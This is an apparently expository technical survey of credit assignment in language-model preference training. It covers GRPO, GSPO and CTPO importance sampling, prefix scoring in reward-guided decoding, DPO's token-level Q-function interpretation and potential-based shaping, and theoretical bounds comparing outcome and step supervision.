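Much of the more recent debate about sequence-level and token-level updates concerns a different problem, which is how to train a policy on responses written by an earlier version of it. Generating responses is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch, and every update after the first has this mismatch. *Importance sampling* corrects for it by multiplying each response's contribution by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

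The ratio of a response's new probability to its old one is nearly useless for long responses. If each of a thousand tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, times more likely. A few such responses would outweigh all the others in the batch.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models, avoids the product by weighting each token by its own ratio, 1.01 in this example. Like RLOO, it samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that scores on different prompts therefore don't have to share a scale. Every token in a response receives the same standardized score.

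In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team argue that GRPO is wrong to correct each token separately. They propose that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Their method, GSPO, takes the geometric mean of the token ratios and applies it to the whole response. If half the tokens had doubled in probability and the other half had halved, GRPO would weight them by 2 and 0.5 before clipping, while GSPO would weight them all by 1. GSPO also clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

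"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compares GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. A single update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same response, which made the token ratios fluctuate. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed a workaround that reused the old choice of experts. GSPO also reached higher accuracy with the same amount of computation, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

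Five months later, many of the same researchers gave token-level updates a partial defense. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token's ratio as 1 + δ_t (this δ is a small change in probability, unrelated to the critic's surprise). When the changes are tiny,

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃)… ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …

A token-level update treats the tokens separately, and it approximates the sequence-level update as long as the policy has barely changed. In the experiments, a basic policy gradient with token-level ratios was the most stable choice when each batch was used for a single update. The ratios were still needed in that case because the generation software and the training software compute slightly different probabilities. With several updates per batch, training stayed stable only when it also clipped tokens and reused the choice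 of experts.

GSPO's benefit may not come from its ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a model of the same type with and without the ratio, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The paper tentatively attributes the benefit to clipping whole responses.

In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose CTPO, a method between the two levels. They show that the correct ratio for a token is the product of the ratios up to and including that token. GRPO ignores the earlier tokens, and the full-response ratio adds noise from later tokens, which cannot affect how the policy reached the current one. CTPO uses the product up to each token and widens the clipping limits as the response gets longer. On four sets of competition math problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43.2% with GRPO,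 47.7% with GSPO and 51.4% with CTPO. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 54.6%, 55.5% and 58.8%, in the same order. With fixed clipping limits, CTPO averaged only 55.7% on the larger model, almost the same as GSPO, so most of the gain there seems to come from the clipping again.

In their developers' tests, GRPO, GSPO and CTPO all start from one score per response and give that same score to every token. They differ in how they correct for old data, so their results provide little evidence about whether assigning credit more finely would help.

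### What the score means before the response is finished

In *reward-guided text generation*, a reward model helps choose each token while the language model stays fixed. For each candidate token, a method called ARGS adds the logarithm of the token's probability to the reward model's score for the text so far with that token added. It then picks the token with the highest total. ARGS therefore uses the reward model to score partial responses, although the reward model has learned only from complete ones.

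Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on comparisons of complete responses may give arbitrary scores to prefixes. In Theorem 1, they first write the score of any prefix as the sum of its tokens' rewards. Comparisons of complete responses constrain only the total for the whole response. A hundred-token response therefore gives one equation for a hundred unknown rewards, and any values with the right total fit the data equally well.

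In one example, a reward model gives every token zero until the last one, which receives the whole score. This model can fit the comparisons perfectly. But if it is used to guide generation, it adds zero to every candidate token until the end of the response, so it has no effect on the tokens before then. PPO can still learn from these rewards because it updates the policy after the final score is available, whereas guided generation has to select each token before that score exists.

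The theorem establishes what the loss permits, but it doesn't predict what a trained network will do. A network uses the same parameters at every position, so some of what it learns about endings could carry over to earlier text. Rashid and colleagues checked this with 40 pairs of summaries, most of which they cut short. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model's scores matched their choices 50% of the time at a quarter of the full length, 43% at half, 50% at three quarters and 80% at full length. These figures are only suggestive, because there were about ten pairs at each length.

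*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* provides stronger evidence from seven models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Reward models with standard training picked the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time when they scored complete responses, but 48% to 60% of the time when they scored only the first half of each response.

By contrast, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found that a reward model's scores for partial and complete responses to 50 prompts had a correlation of 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third. Part of this correlation could come from the free constant for each prompt. If a reward model gives high scores to all responses to one prompt and low scores to all responses to another, partial and final scores will correlate across prompts even if the partial scores don't distinguish good starts from bad ones. Comparing two responses to the same prompt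 removes the constant, so the accuracy figures from such comparisons are more informative here.

### Training on prefixes gives a forecast

As a remedy, Rashid and colleagues train the reward model directly on prefixes. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length and label the prefix of the preferred response as the preferred one. They acknowledge that nobody judged these prefixes and that people would find them hard to judge.

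Their Lemma 2 states what the model learns with unlimited data and enough capacity:

σ(r(prefix 1) − r(prefix 2)) = P(response 1 preferred to response 2, given the two prefixes)

The right-hand side is the probability that the response starting with the first prefix wins. Suppose that in a dataset, responses that begin with a direct answer beat responses that begin with a disclaimer 80% of the time. The direct opening then scores 1.39 points higher, even if raters had no objection to disclaimers and disliked only the vague text that tended to follow them. Because the score predicts how the whole response will be judged, it depends on which policy wrote the continuations. A policy that follows its disclaimers with excellent answers would get an unfairly low score for the opening.

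The lemma also assumes that the forecasts fit the Bradley-Terry form, and they don't always. Suppose prefix A always leads to a response worth 0, prefix B to one worth 4, and prefix C to one worth 4 or −4 with equal probability. A and C each beat the other half the time, so their scores must be equal. But B beats A 98% of the time and C only 75% of the time, so the scores of A and C must differ. In such cases the model can only learn scores that approximate the win rates.

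Rashid and colleagues compared their method, PARGS, with ARGS and with controlled decoding, which learns prefix scores from continuations sampled from the base model. They also compared it with policies they trained with DPO and PPO. A separate reward model scored 100 outputs per method, and GPT-4 compared outputs in pairs. The table shows results for Reddit summaries and for UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied instructions.

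| Method | Summaries: average reward | Summaries: PARGS wins | UltraFeedback: average reward | UltraFeedback: PARGS wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | 75% | −0.04 | 53% (13% ties) |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 73% | 0.01 | 42% (23% ties) |
| DPO | 0.81 | 59% (1% ties) | −0.57 | 65% (7% ties) |
| PPO | 2.41 | 56% | not tested | not tested |
| PARGS | 2.36 | | 0.21 | |

PARGS clearly beat ARGS on summaries, where the only other difference was that ARGS always picked the top token while PARGS sampled. A version of PARGS that also picked the top token still averaged 2.06. But ARGS did far better than the unguided model, which averaged −0.11, so its prefix scores cannot have been entirely arbitrary. ARGS also beat controlled decoding, which learns to forecast as ARGS does not, so learning a forecast evidently doesn't guarantee a useful score.

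PARGS had mixed results against trained policies. On summaries, it matched PPO to within the margin of error. On dialogue, its average reward was −0.88 against DPO's −0.79, and GPT-4 rated it better than DPO only 27% of the time, with 14% ties. Its large win over DPO on UltraFeedback may be partly due to DPO's poor performance there, since DPO's average reward was lower than the untrained model's −0.18. PARGS also needs extra computation during generation, because the reward model has to score ten candidate tokens at every step.

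A prefix score can also predict the final reward instead of the chance of winning. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* adds two terms to the usual loss. One pulls the score at each token toward the final score, and the other pulls it toward the score at the next token. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy halfway through the response rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete responses stayed at about 93.6%. The gains were much smaller in the smallest models. In one response that listed the Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at the error.

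A score of this kind estimates the same quantity as PPO's critic, so one network can produce the score and serve as the critic. Using that network as a fixed critic cut peak memory by 27% and time per training step by 19%, and the resulting policy got similar reward-model scores. In a version that adapted the critic slightly during training, a language model's judgments showed no significant difference between the resulting policy and one trained with ordinary PPO.

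*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores a prefix by the best complete response that could follow it, which can produce a different ranking from scoring by the average response. Suppose one opening leads to a response that scores 5 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, while another always leads to a response that scores 3. The first opening ranks higher by its best response, 5 to 3, but the second ranks higher by its average, 3 to 2, and would win about 69% of comparisons. Which opening should score higher depends on how well the model will write the rest, and a label on two finished responses doesn't contain that information.

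## How does direct preference optimization give every token a score?

A reward model trained on finished responses can leave the scores of individual tokens undetermined. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores a response using the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give it. Because a language model assigns probability one token at a time, the score is a sum with one term per token.

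The original DPO paper derived the training loss by treating the whole response as one action. A later paper derived the same loss by treating each token as an action, which explains what the loss's individual terms mean.

### The response as one action

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any one prompt, this problem has an exact solution:

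π∗(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does better, we can rewrite the goal for an arbitrary policy π:

average reward − penalty = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π∗)

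The policy affects only the last term, which is zero when π equals π∗ and lowers the total otherwise. The highest achievable total is therefore β log Z(x), the soft value of the prompt.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum has far too many terms. DPO avoids it by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π∗(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy in training, π, in the place of π∗ gives the DPO loss for a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂:

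loss = −log σ(β log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

This is the earlier reward-model loss, with β times the log-ratio of the probabilities as the score. A developer can minimize it on the stored comparisons without generating new responses during training.

In the earlier example, the two possible responses were worth 3 and 1, the reference model produced each half the time, and β was 1. The optimal policy produces the better response 88% of the time. Its log-ratios are log(0.88/0.5) = 0.57 and log(0.12/0.5) = −1.43, which are the soft advantages calculated in that example.

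A reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt, but DPO fixes that constant. The policy's probabilities must add up to one, which forces the soft value of every prompt to be zero under DPO's scores. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't reveal the constant, so fixing it loses nothing they could measure. The 2023 paper proves that, under mild assumptions, DPO can match any reward function up to a constant for each prompt.

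Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update gets more weight when the current scores are more wrong. At the start, both scores are zero and the weight is 0.5β. It falls to 0.12β when the preferred response leads by two points and rises to 0.88β when it trails by two. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

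In the DPO paper's test on Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the reference summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

### Each token as an action

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss again, this time in a decision process where each token is an action. In this process, the Q-function of a token has to account for what can happen after it.

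It is easiest to work backwards. At the last token nothing follows, so the problem is the same as before, with the prefix s in the role of the prompt. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by exp(r/β) and rescales. One token earlier, choosing token a earns r(s, a) and leads to the prefix s′, from which the policy can still achieve V_soft(s′). Adding the two gives the soft Q-function:

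Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + V_soft(s′)

This is a *Bellman equation*, which defines the worth of an action now through the worth of the state it leads to. Repeating the step back to the prompt gives the optimal policy at every prefix:

π∗(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp([Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)] / β)

Taking logarithms and substituting the Bellman equation gives the central formula:

β log [π∗(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V_soft(s′) − V_soft(s)

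The left-hand side is the token log-ratio and the right-hand side is the soft advantage. As shown earlier, the soft advantages of a finished response add up to its total reward minus V_soft(prompt), and V_soft(prompt) cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt.

The resulting loss is the same as the one from 2023, so a developer who accepts the token-level account does not have to change any code.

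The optimal token policy also follows from ordinary probability, without reinforcement learning. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) starts from the optimal distribution over whole responses. It adds up the probabilities of all responses that begin with a given prefix and next token, then divides that sum by the total probability of all responses that begin with the prefix. This gives the same policy as working backwards, so a policy that is optimal over whole responses is already optimal token by token.

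### An example with two tokens

Suppose a model writes exactly two tokens, each "a" or "b" (leaving out the end-of-sequence token). The reference model chooses "a" and "b" with equal probability, and β is 1. The response "aa" earns a reward of ln 4, or about 1.386, when it is complete. All other responses earn 0.

The exponential of the reward is 4 for "aa" and 1 for the others, so the soft values are:

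V_soft(a) = ln(½ × 4 + ½ × 1) = ln 2.5 = 0.916

V_soft(b) = ln(½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 0

V_soft(start) = ln(½ × 2.5 + ½ × 1) = ln 1.75 = 0.560

The token log-ratios follow from the central formula. The totals may differ in the last digit because of rounding.

| Response | Reward | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Total | Probability under optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
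| aa | 1.386 | 0.357 | 0.470 | 0.827 | 57% |
| ab | 0 | 0.357 | −0.916 | −0.560 | 14% |
| ba | 0 | −0.560 | 0 | −0.560 | 14% |
| bb | 0 | −0.560 | 0 | −0.560 | 14% |

Although the reward comes only at the end, the first "a" has a positive score because it makes the rewarded response more likely. It has the same score in "ab", where the second token scores −0.916 because it rules out the reward. After an opening "b", the second token scores 0 because it can't affect the reward. The total for "aa" exceeds every other total by 1.386, the same as the difference in reward, and the predicted chance of preferring "aa" to any one of the other responses is 80%.

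The running total after each token is a forecast of the final total. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) proves that it equals β log E[exp(final total / β)], averaged over the ways the reference model might finish the response. After "a", the final total is 0.827 or −0.560 with equal probability, and the formula gives 0.357. Like the prefix scores in the previous section, this forecast depends on which model is assumed to write the rest. Here that is the reference model, and the formula gives more weight to continuations with higher final totals.

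The example also shows how DPO can determine token scores when a general reward model cannot. A general reward model has six token rewards here, two for the first token and four for the second. Comparisons of finished responses fix only the three independent differences among the four totals, so many sets of rewards fit equally well. A policy has only three free numbers, its probabilities of writing "a" at the start, after "a" and after "b", and the three differences are enough to determine them.

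But DPO can learn the score of an opening token only by comparing responses that begin differently. In a comparison of "aa" with "ab", the opening "a" has the same log-ratio in both responses, so it cancels.

### Potential-based shaping

The central formula adds a change in soft value to the reward. In reinforcement learning, this kind of addition is called *potential-based shaping*. A developer chooses any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds its change to each reward:

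r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding the change in a function of the state to each step's reward does not change the optimal policy. The intermediate terms cancel along a path, as the state values do in direct preference optimization, so the sum of the additions depends only on where the path starts and ends.

In the corridor from the introduction, every step earns a reward of −1. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the exit. With shaping, a step toward the exit earns −1 + 1 = 0, and a step away earns −1 − 1 = −2. These shaped rewards are the optimal advantages, and they show immediately which step is better, which the original rewards did not.

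DPO's token scores are rewards shaped in this way, with the soft value as the potential, so they cannot show which tokens the rater thought earned the reward. Suppose the rater in the two-token example actually valued the opening "a" at 1, a second "a" after it at 0.386 and a "b" after it at −1. The totals for "aa" and "ab" are still 1.386 and 0, so the labels, the optimal policy and every log-ratio in the table stay the same. A log-ratio measures how much the token improved or worsened the response's prospects, including any reward the token itself earned.

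Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper shows that for every way of assigning rewards to tokens, some policy has log-ratios that differ from those rewards only by shaping and predict the same preferences. The theorem assumes that both responses start from the same prompt and are finished. DPO can therefore represent the optimal policy for rewards spread over the tokens in any way, even though its inventors derived it for a single reward per response. How close training comes to that policy depends on the data.

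### In what sense is a language model a Q-function?

The 2024 paper has the subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function". At each position, a language model outputs a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum. The optimal policy has the same form if the reference model's contribution is moved into the Q-function:

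Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V_soft(s′)

π∗(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / β) / (sum of exp(Q / β) over all tokens)

So the logits, multiplied by β, can serve as soft Q-values. Papers differ on whether Q includes the reference model, but the log-ratios are the same either way. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the reference model out of Q, as the derivation above did.

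One limit of this reading is that the reward function for which the logits are Q-values need not reflect anything a person wants. Any logits are Q-values for some reward function, even those of a model with random weights, because every model is optimal when its own log-ratios are taken as the reward. Only training on preferences connects the implied reward to what raters chose.

The other limit is that the logits determine Q-values only up to a constant for each prefix. Adding 5 to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the two-token example, adding 5 to both logits after an opening "a" raises the implied rewards of the second tokens by 5 and lowers the implied reward of the opening "a" by 5. This is shaping again, which no comparison can reveal. We can compare logits for different tokens after the same prefix, but a higher logit after a different prefix doesn't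 show that the response is going better.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, with β and the reference model fixed, each token reward function has exactly one optimal Q-function, and each Q-function comes from exactly one reward function. The proof works backwards from the end of the text. If two reward functions differ, there is some token where they differ but after which they agree on every possible continuation. The future values there are equal, so the Q-values must differ. In the other direction, subtracting the next prefix's value and the reference term from Q gives the reward. The proof relies on text only growing, so that no prefix can occur twice along a response. The lemma does not make it possible to recover a rater's token rewards from a trained policy, because many Q-functions produce the same policy.

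*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the same one-to-one correspondence from the chain rule of probability, which writes the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities. Calculating the rewards from the logits takes work proportional to the length of the text, but going the other way takes far more, because each logit includes both the immediate reward and the value of every possible continuation. A model therefore has to learn to produce the logits from only the text so far. Blondel and colleagues checked the correspondence on tiny artificial language models, where exact calculation is possible. For real networks, they prove only a bound on the error, which grows with the length of the response.

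If a DPO model's probabilities contain future value, then searching for a probable response should have a similar effect to searching with a value function. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by summarizing 256 Reddit posts with *beam search*, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. Keeping five improved win rates by 10 to 15% over keeping one, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and the win rates worse. The gain fits the theory, but beam search can also help a language model without preference training, so the gain is weak evidence that the probabilities work as Q-values.

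### Starting from regret instead

The derivations so far assume that people judge by summed reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), the method that Hejna and colleagues proposed in 2023, assumes that they judge by regret. It rewards the policy for staying random instead of penalizing it for leaving a reference model. In that setting the optimal advantage of an action is a multiple of its log-probability:

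A∗(s, a) = α log π∗(a | s)

Here α plays the role of β. The regret model sums advantages over each stretch of behavior, so substituting this formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy:

loss = −log σ(sum of α log π over the preferred clip − sum of α log π over the rejected clip)

The full version also discounts later steps. Replacing the penalty for predictability with a penalty for deviating from a reference model turns each log-probability into a log-ratio, and without discounting, the loss has the same form as the token-level DPO loss. Hejna and colleagues give this version in an appendix and also show that DPO is the special case in which the clips being compared are single actions taken from the same state.

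The choice between regret and reward matters for the robot clips that CPL was designed for, which start in different states and stop partway through a task. For these clips, the policy's log-probabilities are enough to predict the label under the regret model, but not under the partial return model.

In simulated robot tasks with one comparison for every two clips, CPL did better on five of six tasks than a method that first learns a reward function. With image inputs, it also trained 1.6 times as fast. But the labels came from a program that estimated regret, so the experiment shows that CPL works when its assumption is true. With a few hundred human labels, the results were mixed. CPL scored 109.1 to the reward-learning method's 88.6 on one walking task, but 48.3 to 71.6 on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the person who labeled the second task followed a set of rules instead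 of judging by regret.

### Why a token's score can be positive

Token log-ratios can be positive, unlike ordinary optimal advantages. In the two-token example, both tokens of "aa" have an optimal advantage of 0, while the second token of "ab" and an opening "b" each have −1.386. A log-ratio compares a token with the soft value, a kind of average weighted toward the better outcomes, so a token whose value is above this average scores above zero. Positive log-ratios also follow from the probabilities, because a policy that makes one token less likely than the reference model does has to make another more likely.

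However, a token's log-ratio cannot exceed β log(1/π_ref), because no probability can exceed one. In the example, this ceiling is ln 2, or 0.693. If the reference model already gives a token a probability of 99%, the token can score at most 0.01 with β = 1, however much the response depends on it. Its score can still be very negative. As β shrinks, the ceiling falls toward zero and the log-ratios approach the ordinary optimal advantages. With β = 0.1, both tokens of "aa" score 0.07 and the "b" in "ab" scores −1.32.

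For text drawn from the reference model, the average log-ratio is in fact never positive:

average log-ratio at a prefix = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The average score of responses sampled from the reference model is zero when training begins, since the policy and the reference model are then the same, and negative once they differ. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often makes the *preferred* responses less likely. Developers commonly train the reference model on those responses before DPO, so they resemble its typical output and their average score should fall. The loss can still improve as long as the scores of the rejected responses fall further. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, whose quality no rater has checked.

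### Extensions and objections

Several papers extend the Q-function interpretation to models without preference training. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) argues that in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses, the logits are also Q-values up to a term that depends only on the prefix. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) splits a token's log-probability into a task reward and a change in potential, then uses the result as a reward for further training. *LC-ERD* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning.

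The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that one such result holds only if the training text consists of nearly optimal demonstrations. This condition matters because any model is optimal for some reward, so the recovered reward is only as good as the text the model imitates. If the text often contains a particular mistake, the reward will favor that mistake.

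*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) objects to this reading because a Bradley-Terry model of complete responses does not describe preferences between partial ones. This would not matter if the comparisons covered every possible response, because the totals for complete responses would then determine the policy and hence every token's log-ratio. Real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three actions, in which raters compare only the first two and prefer each half the time. A policy that gives the actions probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% and one that gives them 10%, 10% and 80% both fit the labels perfectly. The example concerns CPL, but DPO has the same problem because its loss also depends only on the responses in the data.

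*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) points out that a poorly trained policy may give a token a high probability for reasons unrelated to its quality, and that the reference model can add outliers. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the policy gives it 0.001, the token's score is 2.3 with β = 1, even though neither model would normally write it. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which describe the optimal policy, but a developer has only the policy that training produced, and errors in its probabilities cause errors in the scores. The scores also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) ranked tokens by the size of their scores and found limited overlap between the top 20% at earlier checkpoints and the top 20% at the last one.

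## Can labels on whole responses show which tokens deserve the credit?

DPO trains on labels for whole responses and produces a score for every token. Even with unlimited data, these scores measure something narrower than which tokens led to the rater's approval, and with real data they can also be wrong.

### What unlimited comparisons determine

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and compare every pair of finished responses often enough, the responses' win rates determine each response's total reward, up to an additive constant for each prompt.

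A developer who also fixes β and the reference model can calculate the optimal policy from these totals, and from that the log-ratio of every token, but the rewards of the individual tokens remain unknown.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with two tokens. The first is "Paris" or "Lyon", and the second is a period or an exclamation mark. The reference model chooses each option half the time, and β is 1. One rater awards a point as soon as "Paris" appears. Another awards a point for a correct answer only once it is complete. Both raters give a total of 1 to every "Paris" answer and 0 to every "Lyon" answer, so their labels are indistinguishable.

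| Token | First rater's reward | Second rater's reward | Log-ratio in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Punctuation after "Paris" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Lyon" | 0 | 0 | −0.62 |
| Punctuation after "Lyon" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log-ratios assign all the credit to the city name because the punctuation cannot change the outcome, but they don't show when either rater awarded the point.

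The same freedom exists for any prompt. Take two sets of token rewards that give every finished response the same total, and let D(s) be the difference between their running totals at prefix s. A prefix contains its whole history, so D depends on the prefix alone. The two rewards for the token that extends s to s′ then differ by D(s′) − D(s), which makes one set a shaped version of the other. D is zero at the prompt and at the end of every response, but it can take any value at each unfinished prefix. No number of labels on whole responses can determine those values. An extra assumption can settle them, such as that all the reward arrives with the last token, but the zero rewards for the other tokens then come from the assumption and not from the raters.

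The log-ratios also depend on β and the reference model, which limit how high a token can score. With β = 0.1, the same labels give "Paris" 0.07 and "Lyon" −0.93. The scores are still one point apart, but they now look almost entirely like blame for "Lyon" instead of a mix of credit for "Paris" and blame for "Lyon".

### Outcome labels and step labels

Labeling every step would remove the ambiguity, but it takes far more human effort. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) work out how much a developer loses by labeling only the outcome. They consider a dataset of paths, each H steps long, collected by one policy. Under *process supervision*, the developer sees the reward for every step, while under *outcome supervision*, the developer sees only their total, R.

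Their method for outcome data starts with a class of candidate reward functions and picks the one whose sums best match the observed totals:

r̂ = the candidate r that minimizes the sum of (r(path) − R)² over the dataset

The developer then uses r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards and runs any algorithm that needs them.

Errors on individual steps could cancel. The function r̂ might overrate one step by half a point, underrate another by the same amount, and still get the totals right. A new policy that took only the overrated step would then look better than it is.

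Whether this can happen depends on how paths cross. Suppose a traveler has to cross 20 rivers, each with a left and a right bridge that lead to the same island. If r̂ overrates the left bridge over the first river and underrates the left bridge over the second by the same amount, the total is right for travelers who go left twice but wrong for those who go left and then right. Fitting the totals exposes this error if the data contain both kinds of traveler. The errors that survive are those that overrate both bridges onto an island and underrate both bridges off it by the same amount. These are another case of shaping, and they do no harm because they cancel for every traveler.

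The data therefore have to cover every bridge, but they don't have to cover every route. Jia and colleagues measure this kind of coverage with the *state-action concentrability coefficient*:

C_sa = the largest value of d_π(s, a) / d_off(s, a)

Here d_π(s, a) is the probability that the new policy π reaches state s and takes action a, and d_off(s, a) is the same probability for the policy that collected the data. If the collecting policy chose bridges at random and the new policy always goes left, each left bridge is twice as likely under the new policy, so C_sa is 2. The corresponding ratio for the whole route is 2^20, or about a million.

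Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|estimated return of π − true return of π| ≲ H^(3/2) √(C_sa log(|𝓡| / δ) / n)

where n is the number of labeled paths, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. In words, the error from using filled-in rewards shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, and it depends on how well the data cover single steps. That is also the kind of coverage that algorithms need when they have step labels. Outcome labels do cost something extra, because of the factor H^(3/2). If the paths become twice as long and nothing else changes, the bound calls for eight times as many of them. Jia and colleagues leave the removal of such factors to later research. They conclude that outcome supervision is otherwise no harder statistically, and that any gap developers see in practice probably comes from their algorithms.

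The proof uses the fact that what happens after a state doesn't depend on how a trajectory reached it. If the error accumulated before a state varied among the trajectories that reach it, later errors could not reliably offset it, and many totals would be wrong. So if the errors in the totals are small, the error accumulated before each commonly visited state must be nearly constant across those trajectories. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and C_sa limits how much more often the new policy can visit them.

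Similar bounds hold for comparisons. Theorem 4 covers reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Theorem 5 covers DPO if the optimal policy is among the candidates and the log-ratios of whole paths are bounded. Both bounds contain the factor V_max e^(2V_max), where V_max is the range of possible total rewards. For a range of 5, the exponential alone is about 22,000. The factor grows exponentially because a much better response wins nearly every comparison, so the labels carry little information about how much better it is. Jia and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley-Terry model rather than to their proof.

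Jia and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation for language models. Two different drafts never lead to the same prefix, and at the last token the prefix and the token together make up the entire response. The coverage of single steps is then the same as the coverage of whole responses. With two options at each of 20 tokens, the coefficient is again about a million. The improved bound for DPO is therefore useful mainly for tasks such as robotics, where different paths can lead to the same state.

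Step labels would have the same coverage problem in text. The theorem therefore supports the claim that outcome labels are not much worse than step labels, but it cannot show that a realistic number of either kind would be enough. The coverage coefficient doesn't account for the way real networks treat similar prefixes alike. This could serve the same purpose as the islands, so real networks may need less data than the bound suggests.

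### Which step scores are safe to train on

Jia and colleagues also compare two ways of turning estimates from sampled completions, such as Math-Shepherd's, into step rewards. One uses the Q-function, Q^μ, which is the expected return after a step if μ, the policy that writes the completions, finishes the response. The other uses the advantage, A^μ, which is the change in that expected return caused by the step.

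Theorem 6 shows that the advantage of any policy μ, even a poor one, is a valid reward, because a policy that maximizes the summed advantage also maximizes the original reward. For text, this follows from the cancellation shown earlier, which holds for any policy's values. If the developer has only an estimate of the advantage, the possible loss grows with the estimation error, the number of steps and the gaps in coverage.

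A Q-function has no such guarantee. Theorem 7 gives a task and a policy μ for which the best policy according to summed Q-values falls at least a third of a point short of the true optimum, when total rewards lie between 0 and 1.

For example, a math problem has an elegant solution worth 1 and a routine solution worth 0.8, each three steps long. The policy μ always starts the routine solution and completes it correctly. When it has to continue the elegant solution, it usually makes a mistake and averages 0.3.

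| Solution | Q^μ of each step | Sum | A^μ of each step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elegant | 0.3, 0.3, 1 | 1.6 | −0.5, 0, 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Routine | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Summing the Q-values counts the same expected outcome three times, so it favors the solution that looks promising early. Summing the advantages counts each change in the expected outcome once and ranks the elegant solution first by 0.2, which is the true difference. The problem is specific to sums, since Q-values and advantages rank alternative next steps from the same prefix the same way.

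More than one reward can be valid. If μ were skilled at the elegant solution and always began with it, every elegant step would have an advantage of 0, and the first routine step would have an advantage of −0.2. The elegant solution's first step would then get no penalty, compared with a penalty of 0.5 in the other case, although both sets of scores lead to the same optimal policy.

### Pairs that differ in one place

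A developer can make labels on whole responses more informative by choosing the pairs well. If every rejected biography in a dataset gives the wrong year of birth and also leaves out the birthplace, the labels can't show which fault matters more. A pair of biographies that differ only in the year can show this, because all the log-ratios before the year cancel.

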